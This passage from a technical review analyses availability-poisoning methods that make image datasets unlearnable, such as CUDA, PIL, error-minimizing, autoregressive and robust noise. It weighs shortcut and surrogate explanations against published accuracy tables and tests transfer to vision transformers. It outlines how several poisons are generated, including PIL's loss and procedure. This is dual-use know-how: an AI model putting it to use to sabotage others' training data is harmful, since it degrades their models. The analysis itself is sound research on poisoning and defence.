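Networks still learn to associate the blur with the label. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CUDA images classifies 23.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy rises to 93.2% when the test images have the blur of their own class and falls to 6.4% when they have the blur of another class. In Li and colleagues' experiments with artificial data drawn from two normal distributions, accuracy improved when the matrices varied more within a class or became more alike between classes. The harm to the victim network therefore seems to come from a consistent link between the blur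 and the label.

Sharpening the images with randomly varied filters and then removing their fine detail raises a ResNet-18's accuracy to 78.5%, while either step alone leaves it below 40%.

However, CUDA is weak evidence about faint poisons, because its changes have an average L2 length of 6.6, compared with about 1 to 1.7 for most of the others. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that a ResNet-18 reached 87.5% accuracy when CUDA was limited to 8/255 per pixel value.

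### Mutual information as a rival explanation

Zhu and colleagues think linear shortcuts can't fully explain how availability poisons work, and they propose a different explanation. A linear classifier trained on images with error-minimizing noise still classified 32.1% of clean test images correctly, not far below the 39.1% it reached with clean training data. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 24.2%. They argue that if the poison worked through a linear shortcut, the linear classifier should have lost more accuracy.

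This objection isn't very strong. A linear classifier's score is the sum of the pattern's contribution and the photograph's, so the photograph still contributes when a test image lacks the pattern. A deep network may combine features in other ways and may never learn useful features from the photographs.

Their own explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the features $Z$ of a clean image and the features $Z'$ of its poisoned version, it is

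$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Z,Z')}{p(Z)\,p(Z')}\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability density. The value is zero if the two are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues claim that poisons work by lowering this number. Because mutual information is very hard to estimate for hundreds of features at once, they projected the features onto random directions, estimated it for each pair of projections and averaged 2,000 such estimates.

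With ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 for harmless random noise, 0.640 for error-minimizing noise, 0.587 for error-maximizing noise and 0.562 for autoregressive noise. A new poison designed to reduce the estimate gave the lowest value, 0.497.

They ranked ten kinds of noise by how much each lowered accuracy and by how much each lowered mutual information, and the rank correlation was 0.78. The ten include harmless random noise, which ranks last on both measures, and their own poison, which ranks first on both. Without those two, the correlation is 0.57. With only eight poisons left, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in seven. Autoregressive noise, for example, lowers mutual information more than error-maximizing noise does but harms the network less.

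Across the nine poisons for which Zhu and colleagues measured both, the loss of accuracy has a correlation of 0.70 with mutual information but only 0.03 with the linear separability of the perturbations. However, most of those poisons are more than 90% separable, so separability varies too little to explain much of the difference between them.

The theoretical argument is weaker than the correlation. Under assumptions that include normally distributed features within each class, Zhu and colleagues prove

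$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{poisoned}}-4I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12 d.$$

$R$ is the network's expected error on each kind of data, $H(Y)$ measures how unpredictable the labels are, and $d$ measures the distance between the clean and poisoned features. When mutual information falls, the upper limit on the clean error rises, but the error itself may not. The theorem therefore can't show that lower mutual information harms the network.

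Zhu and colleagues' results for adversarial training show that a similar drop in mutual information can barely affect accuracy. With normal training, error-minimizing noise lowers mutual information by 0.072 and accuracy by 70 points. With adversarial training at 8/255, it lowers mutual information by 0.073 and accuracy by half a point. They note that random noise also lowers mutual information more under adversarial training, so the poison causes a smaller drop beyond that of random noise. But this extra drop is still about 60% as large as under normal training, while the loss of accuracy almost disappears.

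Mutual information may describe the damage better than it explains the cause. The researchers measure it on features from a network already trained on the poison. If that network responds to the added pattern and not to the dog, its features for the clean and poisoned pictures will have little in common, which the shortcut account also predicts.

The design of the new poison supports the same conclusion. To lower mutual information, Zhu and colleagues adjust the perturbations until images of the same class have similar features and images of different classes don't. This also tends to create a shortcut, and a linear classifier fits 99.9% of the resulting perturbations. Adding a penalty on mutual information to error-minimizing noise did lower a ResNet-18's accuracy from 24.2% to 15.6%, so mutual information is useful for designing poisons. But it depends on a particular trained network, so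 measuring it doesn't show in advance which perturbations will work on an untested architecture.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* makes another general proposal, that poisons push deep networks to behave more like linear ones. To test this, the researchers moved every pixel of a test image one small step in the direction that raises the loss. This works best if the network is nearly linear over that distance. When half of the training images were poisoned, a step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 points more than it did for networks trained on clean data alone. Autoregressive noise had one of the largest effects, although recognizing it takes a nonlinear operation. The test may therefore measure reliance on faint features, which would make a network fragile whether or not it had become more linear.

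### Simple for which network?

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest replacing "linearly separable" with "simple", because a small convolutional network can classify autoregressive noise. The new wording fits the evidence better but risks being circular, because no experiment could contradict the account if a pattern counts as simple whenever networks learn it.

How simple a pattern is depends on the network. Zhu and colleagues tested several poisons on fully connected networks, which have no filters that slide across the image, and on LeNet-5, a small, early convolutional network. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

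| Training data | Two-layer fully connected | Three-layer fully connected | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.2 | 62.1 | 80.7 | 94.5 |
| Error-minimizing | 32.5 | 28.5 | 26.3 | 24.2 |
| NTGA | 39.3 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 23.1 |
| Error-maximizing | 55.8 | 61.0 | 31.4 | 11.2 |
| Autoregressive | 56.8 | 62.0 | 73.3 | 17.4 |

Autoregressive noise has no effect on the fully connected networks, as expected if a network needs sliding filters to learn the rule. Error-maximizing noise hardly affects them either, although its perturbations are largely linearly separable on their own.

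Across Zhu and colleagues' nine poisons, how well a linear classifier fits the poisoned images has a rank correlation of 0.72 with the harm to the two-layer fully connected network, but only 0.28 with the harm to ResNet-18. Linear separability may therefore be a reasonable measure of simplicity for fully connected networks and a poor one for convolutional networks. This claim isn't circular, because the linear fit doesn't involve the victim network.

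For convolutional networks, a similar measure might be the size of the smallest convolutional classifier that can recognize the pattern. By that standard, autoregressive noise is very simple. Its rules for all ten classes have 240 coefficients in total, while a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 30,720 weights and still fails to recognize the pattern. But LeNet-5, which is also convolutional, loses only seven points to this noise. Training may not find the right filters even if a small network could contain them, so a useful measure has to take learning into account.

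Researchers could train one modern convolutional network to predict the label from the perturbations alone, using the same crops and flips as a real victim. The number of examples it needs would measure simplicity without depending on how well any victim does on clean photographs. They could then use that number to predict how other architectures will respond to each poison.

Class-wise random noise would make this a demanding test. A linear classifier fits it perfectly, even in the poisoned images, yet it barely harms VGG-19 or EfficientNet. The weaker version of the shortcut account would gain support if this noise were hard to learn with crops and flips. But if it were as easy to learn as autoregressive noise, simplicity could not explain why autoregressive noise transfers to those two networks and class-wise noise doesn't.

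## Experiments that separate the two accounts

The surrogate account and the shortcut account overlap, but some of their predictions differ. If shared features cause transfer, images that fool many trained networks should make strong poisons, and a surrogate that resembles no deep network should make weak ones. If a simple pattern is enough, neither prediction has to hold, but a victim network that has learned the pattern should also classify a different photograph by it when the pattern is added.

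### Do images that fool more networks make stronger poisons?

In their study of how quickly networks fit poisons, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also measured how well the poisoned images worked as ordinary adversarial examples. They trained four networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and counted how many images in each poison these networks misclassified. Then they trained a new ResNet-18 on each poison.

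Six of the poisons came from targeted attacks within the usual 8/255 budget. Three used PGD and three used a momentum method, which follows a running average of past gradients. Three others used functional attacks, which the budget doesn't limit. The simplest recolours a picture by applying one function to every pixel, so pixels of the same colour change in the same way. The second also shifts pixels slightly, and the third does both and adds PGD noise. The table gives percentages.

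| Poison | ResNet-18 fooled | VGG-19 fooled | Average fooled, four networks | Clean test accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | 8.4 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 14.2 | 7.6 | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 83.9 | 65.6 | 80.3 | 11.6 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 95.6 | 84.6 | 91.7 | 8.2 |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 38.4 | 20.2 | 33.6 | 25.3 |
| Momentum, 100 steps | 53.2 | 22.8 | 41.5 | 14.6 |
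| Momentum, 250 steps | 48.7 | 20.7 | 38.1 | 12.4 |
| Colour | 95.0 | 38.9 | 59.6 | 86.9 |
| Colour and spatial | 100.0 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| Colour, spatial and additive | 100.0 | 83.5 | 91.1 | 80.0 |

The combined colour, spatial and additive attack fools the four networks 91% of the time, but a ResNet-18 trained on its images still reaches 80% accuracy. The 250-step momentum attack fools them only 38% of the time, yet a ResNet-18 trained on its images reaches just 12.4% accuracy. Across all ten poisons, the rank correlation between the average fooling rate and the ResNet-18's final accuracy is 0.02, so the fooling rate is not a useful general guide to a poison's strength.

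Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' conclusion that more transferable attacks don't make stronger poisons depends mostly on the functional attacks. The 250-step PGD attack has the highest fooling rate and is the strongest poison. Among the six PGD and momentum attacks, the rank correlation between fooling rate and poison strength is 0.94, whether strength means low final accuracy or low peak accuracy. Six attacks are few, though, and the two weakest both used only ten steps, so the number of steps may explain the correlation. The two shorter PGD attacks also used a ResNet-50 surrogate, while the others used a ResNet-18.

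Those attacks probably fail as poisons because their changes are only weakly related to the label. They fit a separate recolouring to each picture, so the dog pictures need not share any change that a network could use to recognize them. Fowl and colleagues gave a similar reason for the weakness of their untargeted poison on ImageNet. Fooling a trained network is therefore not enough to poison a new one. It also seems unnecessary, since the random noise fools few networks and still leaves a ResNet-18 near chance accuracy.

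These results show how strong a poison is against one architecture, ResNet-18, not whether it transfers. Class-wise random noise does little harm to VGG-19 and EfficientNet. A supporter of the surrogate account could point out that this noise fools few networks and also poisons few architectures.

The order of the architectures gives the surrogate account some further support. The 250-step PGD images fooled a MobileNet most often, then ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and VGG-19. In Fowl and colleagues' tests of the untargeted poison at 4/255, MobileNetV2 lost the most accuracy, followed by the same three networks in the same order. But two orderings of four networks would match by chance one time in 24, and the first two fooling rates differ by only 0.2 points. VGG networks also tend to resist patterns made without a surrogate, so VGG-19's position may not be due to shared features.

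### Replacing the deep surrogate with a linear one

A more direct test keeps the surrogate but makes it as unlike a deep network as possible. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* introduces a poison of the same name, PIL, whose surrogate is a linear classifier with no hidden layers. The procedure is:

1. Train the linear classifier $f$ on the clean images for 30 iterations.
2. Give each image a random perturbation $\delta$ within 8/255.
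3. Move every value of $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the loss below, and cut back any value beyond 8/255. Do this 30 times with the classifier's weights fixed.
4. Subtract $\delta$ from the photograph and release the result with its correct label.

The loss has two terms:

$$L(\delta)=\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\delta),\,u\big)$$

The first term, the shortcut term, uses the cross-entropy, CE, which is small when the classifier confidently assigns the perturbation alone to the correct class $y$. The second term is meant to hide the photograph's content. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, to measure how far the classifier's predictions for the released image are from $u$, which gives every class the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ is normally 0.9, so the shortcut term dominates.

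The classifier scores $\delta$ as strongly dog-like, so subtracting $\delta$ from a dog picture lowers the picture's dog score. In this respect PIL resembles untargeted error-maximizing noise with a linear surrogate. The victim model has to learn to associate the faint pattern $-\delta$, which the classifier scores as the opposite of dog-like, with the label "dog".

The table gives clean test accuracy, in percent, for five convolutional networks trained on PIL images.

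| Victim | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.9 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| VGG-19 | 9.1 | 15.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.6 | 17.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.5 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

When trained on clean data, these networks scored above 95% on SVHN, 90–94% on CIFAR-10 and 65–75% on CIFAR-100. On the ImageNet subset, VGG-19 reached only 36% and the others 66–77%. PIL reduces every network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset to close to 1%, the rate expected from guessing among 100 classes.

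Generating PIL for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 28 minutes for error-minimizing noise and 11 hours for targeted error-maximizing noise. In the same tests, PIL reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy more than either of them. Only Chen and colleagues' ensemble of saved networks reduced it further, to 8.9%, but that method took more than seven hours.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a surrogate has to resemble the victim, because a linear classifier has no filters or intermediate features. But it still classifies about 40% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it learns some real features of photographs, such as typical colours. Deep networks might share those simple features.

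### Which part of the loss matters

The researchers varied $\lambda$ to see what each term contributes. The next table shows the clean test accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 trained with random crops and flips.

| Dataset | λ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 84.0 | 56.7 | 38.6 | 26.1 | 16.0 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 33.1 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

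Without the shortcut term, the poison has almost no effect: a ResNet-18 learns from the released photographs nearly as well as from clean ones, even though the linear classifier can no longer identify what is in them. Without the other term, the poison works about as well as before. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* credits this other term with making the protection more stable across six kinds of data augmentation. Averaged over the six, the victim's accuracy is 14.8% with the term ($\lambda=0.9$) and 16.5% without it ($\lambda=1$). That difference is too small to rely on, because accuracy ranged from 12.8% to 16.0% in repeated tests of the standard setting.

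The shortcut term also has a property that makes the result easier to interpret. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\delta),y\big)=-\Big(w_y-\sum_k p_k w_k\Big),$$

where $w_k$ holds the linear classifier's weights for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability it gives that class. The photograph $x$ doesn't appear. At $\lambda=1$, the perturbations within a class therefore differ only because of their random starting values, and the updates push them all towards roughly the same pattern. PIL then becomes almost a class-wise poison whose patterns come from the signs of a linear classifier's weights. At $\lambda=0.9$, the photograph has some influence, but probably not much.

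If the linear classifier has random weights, the pattern is close to class-wise random noise. PIL still protected the images when the researchers used an untrained classifier. With random rotations added to the usual augmentation, a ResNet-18 reached 28.0% accuracy with this version and 18.2% with the normal one. An untrained classifier has learned no features from photographs, so shared features can't explain why this version works, at least against a ResNet-18.

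Training the linear classifier may matter more for transfer. Class-wise random noise with an L2 budget of 1 left VGG-19 with 82% accuracy, whereas PIL reduces it to 15.2%. Part of the difference must come from PIL's larger budget, but the shape of the pattern may also help. Weights learned from photographs probably vary more smoothly across the image than random noise does, which would make the pattern less sensitive to random crops. Separating these explanations would require training VGG-19 on both versions of PIL with the same budget.

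### Moving perturbations onto other photographs

If a victim has learned a pattern independent of the photograph, it should label a truck with a dog's perturbation "dog". Victims trained on the synthetic block patterns did so about 94% of the time, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports the same test for other poisons. The researchers moved perturbations onto both the original training photographs and unseen test photographs, and counted an answer as correct when it matched the perturbation's label.

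A victim that used only the photograph would score about 10%, because the photograph contains no information about a randomly chosen perturbation. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for ResNet-18 victims. Robust error-minimizing noise is a version of error-minimizing noise that Fu and colleagues designed to withstand adversarial training.

| Poison | Clean training photographs | Training photographs with moved perturbations | Test photographs with moved perturbations |
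|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 11.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| PIL | 22.4 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| NTGA | 31.3 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 20.0 | 17.7 | 18.0 |

If a victim model follows the perturbation on a fraction $q$ of the images and its other predictions are unrelated to the perturbation, its accuracy is $q+(1-q)/10$. On the test photographs, $q$ is about 99% for autoregressive noise and 87% for NTGA, but only 9% for robust error-minimizing noise.

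High scores are strong evidence for the shortcut account, because they show directly what the trained network responds to. NTGA's score is especially informative because NTGA is made with a surrogate. The paper also lists ordinary error-minimizing noise, but not the error-maximizing poisons, among the poisons with relatively high scores. A poison made with a deep surrogate can therefore still be a pattern that works on any photograph.

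The victim trained on robust error-minimizing noise recognizes only 20% of clean photographs, so the low score for this noise doesn't mean that the victim learned from the photographs. The victim seems to depend on each perturbation in combination with its own photograph. The poisoner optimizes the perturbation on that photograph, so the noise may strengthen or cancel details that other photographs lack. A simple pattern that works regardless of the photograph can't explain this poison.

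Error-maximizing noise could give a low score for a similar reason. PGD finds a change that makes the surrogate classify one particular photograph of a dog as a cat, perhaps by altering existing edges. The same change may not produce cat features when added to a photograph of a truck. Fowl and colleagues' experiments with corrected labels are consistent with this explanation because they kept each perturbation on the photograph it was made for. Those perturbations are linearly separable, but a victim model does not necessarily use that separability.

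### Does poisoning make networks more linear?

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes that its linear surrogate succeeds because poisons make deep networks more linear. As evidence, it reports that poisoned networks lose more accuracy under a one-step attack on the pixels.

The table compares ResNet-18 networks trained on mixtures of clean and poisoned images with networks trained on only the clean part of each mixture. It shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the mixed networks lost at a step of 1/255.

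| Poison | 10% poisoned | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIL | 1.4 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 35.0 |
| Error-minimizing | 4.1 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 32.0 |
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 0.9 | −0.1 | 25.4 | 32.0 |

The networks are clearly more fragile when half or more of the images are poisoned, but the effect is less consistent at lower proportions. The network with 30% error-maximizing noise was slightly less fragile than its clean counterpart at every step size, although the researchers describe the increase in vulnerability as particularly strong from 30% onwards.

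The attack is a poor measure of linearity, because a steep function is also easy to attack. For a step of size $\epsilon$, the loss changes by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,s^\top Hs,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of its entries, $s$ contains their signs and $H$ describes the curvature. A more linear network has a smaller second term. But a network with a larger gradient also loses more accuracy, whether or not its curvature has changed.

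Reliance on a faint pattern could easily make the gradient larger, and the paper's other measurements fit this explanation. The researchers calculated the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each pixel value, for networks trained on clean and PIL images. Its average largest singular value, which measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, rose from 69.0 to 72.8 with PIL, and the smallest rose from 0.33 to 0.80. The network became more sensitive in nearly every direction, but a larger Jacobian doesn't show that the network is linear, because a linear network has the same Jacobian for every image.

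The mixed networks are also far from linear overall. With half of the images poisoned, they classified about 89–91% of clean test images correctly, while linear classifiers reach only 40–54%. If poisoning makes these networks more linear, the change must be local or small. A better test would compare the one-step attack with an attack that recomputes the gradient many times. The extra steps should gain almost nothing near an image where the network is linear.

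PIL's success doesn't depend on this theory. A network can learn a linearly separable pattern and still be highly nonlinear in everything else it does.

### What a deep surrogate still adds

A linear classifier can produce a strong poison in under a minute, while other methods take hours because they use deep networks. The extra computation may make a poison stronger when the poisoner can alter only a few people's images. Fowl and colleagues used a pretrained face-recognition network to perturb the photographs of selected people in WebFace, and the victim model then recognized those people 8% of the time. The figures were 16% for Huang and colleagues' noise and 13.6% for the synthetic block patterns.

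Deep surrogates can also make a poison harder to remove. Projecting out a linear classifier's weight directions barely weakened targeted error-maximizing noise, but it would probably remove most of the harm from PIL, whose patterns are nearly class-wise.

Robust error-minimizing noise has the clearest advantage over the other two poisons when the victim uses adversarial training. With training perturbations of 4/255, a ResNet-18 reached only 42.8% accuracy when trained on images with this noise, compared with 83.4% for PIL images, 84.7% for images with synthetic block patterns, and 86.4% for clean images. At 8/255, however, the noise had no effect.

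Using a deep surrogate isn't enough to make noise withstand adversarial training, which also defeats ordinary error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* that the surrogate itself must become robust. In Fu and colleagues' method, they say, the protective noise can be larger than the adversarial perturbation used in training, so the surrogate trains on almost the same easy images as in ordinary error-minimizing training.

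Their own method repeats three steps. It first finds noise of up to 8/255 that lowers the surrogate's loss. It then holds that noise fixed and finds an attack of up to 4/255 that raises the loss again. Then it trains the surrogate on images containing both the noise and the attack. A penalty keeps the surrogate's predictions on clean images close to uniform, so that the surrogate learns as little as possible from the photographs.

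Fang and colleagues tested the noise on five architectures, all with adversarial training at 4/255. The poisons were generated with ResNet-18 surrogates. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

| Victim | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Fu | CIFAR-10, Fang | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, Fu | CIFAR-100, Fang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.5 | 48.2 | 23.1 | 64.5 | 27.4 | 23.0 |
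| ResNet-50 | 89.8 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 66.9 | 26.0 | 21.5 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.2 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 68.6 | 27.7 | 20.1 |
| VGG-16 | 87.5 | 65.2 | 37.8 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 55.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 72.4 | 53.7 | 56.6 | 52.3 |

Here the victim's resemblance to the surrogate seems to matter. Both poisons severely harm the three residual networks, which share the surrogate's basic design. On CIFAR-100, the poisons have almost no effect on VGG-16 or DenseNet-121. With ordinary training, however, a linear surrogate is enough to poison networks of both kinds. Adversarial training may remove the simple patterns that any convolutional network can learn and leave perturbations that depend more on the surrogate's design.

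Another explanation is that VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 are worse at fitting any difficult signal under adversarial training, since they also have the lowest accuracy on clean data. That could explain much of the result for DenseNet-121. It is less convincing for VGG-16, which on CIFAR-10 trails ResNet-18 by only two points on clean data but keeps about 15 points more accuracy on Fang and colleagues' poison.

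## Vision transformers trained from scratch on poisoned data

A poison that works on every convolutional network may contain a pattern that almost any network would learn, or only one that small sliding filters detect well. Vision transformers, which combine image patches through self-attention, can help distinguish these possibilities. A poison made with a ResNet-18 should be weaker against a transformer if transfer depends on shared features, but a simple pattern should still work if simplicity is enough.

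Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced autoregressive noise in 2022 and tested it and five other poisons on six convolutional networks and a transformer with four-pixel patches. Every perturbation had an L2 norm of 1, and the error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise was generated using a ResNet-18. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Poison | Average of six convolutional networks | Highest of the six | Transformer |
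|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 25.8 | 32.2 | 41.0 |
| Error-maximizing | 17.0 | 20.3 | 41.7 |
| Four regions | 22.7 | 25.4 | 35.2 |
| 16 regions | 18.2 | 24.2 | 25.5 |
| Class-wise random noise | 42.7 | 86.9 | 74.5 |
| Autoregressive | 12.8 | 15.2 | 19.7 |

The transformer was more accurate than every convolutional network when trained on five of the six poisons. Autoregressive noise was the strongest poison against it, which surprised the researchers because they had designed the noise for convolutions. The two poisons made with a ResNet-18 lost more of their strength than autoregressive noise or the region patterns did, as the surrogate account predicts. But the transformer resisted class-wise random noise the most, and that noise is made without a surrogate. The paper gives no accuracy for a transformer trained on clean images, so we can't tell how much of its normal accuracy each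 poison removed.

### Accuracy retained above chance

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues supplied the missing baseline in 2023, when they trained a transformer and a ResNet-18 on eleven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. With clean training data, the transformer reached 85.0% and the ResNet-18 reached 94.4%. A transformer that scores 25% has therefore lost less than a ResNet-18 with the same score. To correct for this, we can calculate the share of above-chance accuracy that each network retains:

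$$r=\frac{a_{\text{poisoned}}-10}{a_{\text{clean}}-10}$$

Here $a$ is clean test accuracy in percent, and 10% is the accuracy expected from guessing. With error-minimizing noise, the transformer retains $(25.39-10)/(84.99-10)$, or about 21%, of its above-chance accuracy, and the ResNet-18 retains about 17%. The next table gives both measures, in percent.

| Training data | ResNet-18 accuracy | Transformer accuracy | ResNet-18 retained | Transformer retained |
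|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4 | 85.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.6 | 25.4 | 17.3 | 20.5 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.5 | 12.2 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 26.9 | 28.2 | 20.0 | 24.3 |
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 8.0 | 31.3 | −2.4 | 28.4 |
| NTGA | 40.8 | 32.7 | 36.5 | 30.2 |
| Autoregressive | 13.8 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Synthetic separable | 25.8 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 25.9 |
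| Four regions | 10.3 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.0 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.4 | 21.6 | 6.3 | 15.4 |
| One pixel plus error-minimizing | 20.1 | 20.7 | 12.0 | 14.3 |

The transformer retains more accuracy than the ResNet-18 with nine of the eleven poisons, but the gap exceeds ten points only with error-maximizing noise and class-wise random noise. Excluding those two, the transformer retains 16.6% on average and the ResNet-18 13.4%, so most of the remaining poisons transfer to the transformer with little loss of strength.

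Error-maximizing noise and class-wise random noise both transfer less well to transformers. Only error-maximizing noise is made with a surrogate model, a ResNet-18, so weaker transfer is not specific to poisons made with a surrogate. Error-minimizing noise is also made with a ResNet-18, and it hardly weakens on transformers.

The retained share is hard to interpret when a victim makes systematic errors. The ResNet-18 scores below chance on error-maximizing noise because it attaches the wrong labels to real features, so its share is negative even though it learned those features. Part of the 31-point gap may reflect how consistently each network learned the wrong labels.

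### Whether the budget explains the change

The transformer resisted most of these poisons much better in the 2022 experiments than in the 2023 ones. The most likely reason is the larger perturbation budget in 2023, when most of the poisons could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. That allows an L2 length of up to 1.74, compared with 1 in the earlier paper.

Autoregressive noise had an L2 length of 1 in both papers, so it serves as a control for the change in budget. The transformer's accuracy with this noise fell only from 19.7% to 17.1%. Accuracy fell more where the budget grew, by 10 points with error-maximizing noise, 16 with error-minimizing noise, 20 with four-region noise and 45 with class-wise random noise.

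Experiments on a ResNet-18 also support this explanation. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues halved the L2 length of the perturbations from 1 to 0.5, which raised accuracy by 8 points with error-maximizing noise, 21 with error-minimizing noise, 37 with four-region noise and 75 with random noise. The poisons most sensitive to the budget on a ResNet-18 are also the ones whose effect on the transformer changed most between the two papers. The papers also differ in training length (100 epochs in the first and 60 in the second) and apparently in the version of error-maximizing noise, so the budget may not explain the whole change.

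Class-wise random noise seems to need a minimum strength to work as a poison, and that minimum is higher for the transformer. A ResNet-18 reached 93.8% accuracy with noise of length 0.5 and 18.5% with noise of length 1. The transformer reached 74.5% at length 1 and dropped to 29.7% only at length 1.74.

### Newer results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested nine poisons on ViT-B, a 12-layer transformer. They trained it for 200 epochs and reduced its patch width from the usual 16 pixels to four, so standard pretrained weights wouldn't fit without alteration. These details and its clean accuracy of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and 66.5% on CIFAR-100 suggest that they trained it from scratch. The same reasoning applies to the 2022 and 2023 transformers, which also had four-pixel patches.

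The next table gives the retained share, in percent, for seven of the poisons. For CIFAR-100, the calculation uses 1% as chance accuracy. TUE (transferable unlearnable examples) comes from a ResNet-18 and a network trained without labels. Zhu and colleagues designed MI-UE to reduce mutual information.

| Poison | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Transformer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Transformer, CIFAR-100 |
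|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 16.8 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.3 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Error-maximizing | 1.4 | 17.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| NTGA | 15.5 | 41.5 | 2.7 | 16.1 |
| Autoregressive | 8.8 | 17.5 | 6.9 | 35.2 |
| TUE | 1.5 | 31.6 | 0.4 | 12.8 |
| MI-UE | −0.1 | 6.8 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

On each dataset, the transformer retained more than the ResNet-18 with eight of the nine poisons. This is better evidence of a general difference than the 2023 results alone. The size of the difference is uncertain because, for the five poisons in both papers, the transformer's retained share on CIFAR-10 differs between the papers by 1 to 11 points. The result for NTGA also reverses, with the ResNet-18 resisting it better in 2023 and the transformer resisting it better in 2026.

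CIFAR-100 also changes which poisons look architecture-independent. Autoregressive noise left the transformer with 24.1% accuracy, the highest of the nine poisons, while error-maximizing noise left it with 3.2%. If the transformer resisted error-maximizing noise because it couldn't use a ResNet's features, it should have resisted that noise on both datasets.

The weakness of autoregressive noise on CIFAR-100 may come from the similarity of its rules. To find 100 different rules, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues lowered the minimum difference between them from 10 to 3, measured by how strongly the filter for one rule responds to noise made with another. More similar rules are harder to tell apart, which may matter more for a transformer than for a network with many sliding filters.

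Larger transformers were slightly easier to poison. Zhu and colleagues found that models with 12, 24 and 32 layers reached 27.4%, 26.3% and 25.9% accuracy with error-minimizing noise. With MI-UE, accuracy fell from 15.5% to 13.8% as the models grew. The transformer's resistance therefore doesn't seem to come from extra capacity to learn the photographs in addition to the pattern.

### Poisons made with a transformer

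If the surrogate account is right, replacing the ResNet-18 surrogate with a transformer should help more when the victim is also a transformer. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough test. One experiment used a ResNet-18 surrogate for every victim, and another apparently used a surrogate of each victim's own architecture, including the transformer's. The transformer's clean accuracy was 72.3%, far below what pretrained transformers normally reach, so it too probably started from random weights.

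The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The convolutional figures are averages over ResNet-50, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121. A small network generates the GUE perturbations, and PUE stands for provably unlearnable examples.

| Poison | Convolutional victims, ResNet-18 surrogate | Convolutional victims, matching surrogate | Transformer, ResNet-18 surrogate | Transformer, matching surrogate |
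|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 21.9 | 18.6 | 24.4 | 29.7 |
| TUE | 19.0 | 15.0 | 26.3 | 15.3 |
| GUE | 13.5 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 12.8 |
| PUE | 18.1 | 15.6 | 20.1 | 19.4 |
| FUSE | 11.7 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 10.1 |

Using a matching surrogate lowers accuracy by an average of 2.2 points for the transformer and 2.4 points for the convolutional networks. If transfer depended on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim, matching should strengthen the poison more for the transformer, because a ResNet-18 resembles a ResNet-50 much more than it resembles a transformer. Generating the poison with a transformer does make TUE 11 points stronger, but it makes error-minimizing noise 5 points weaker. Shared features may therefore matter for TUE without explaining transfer in general.

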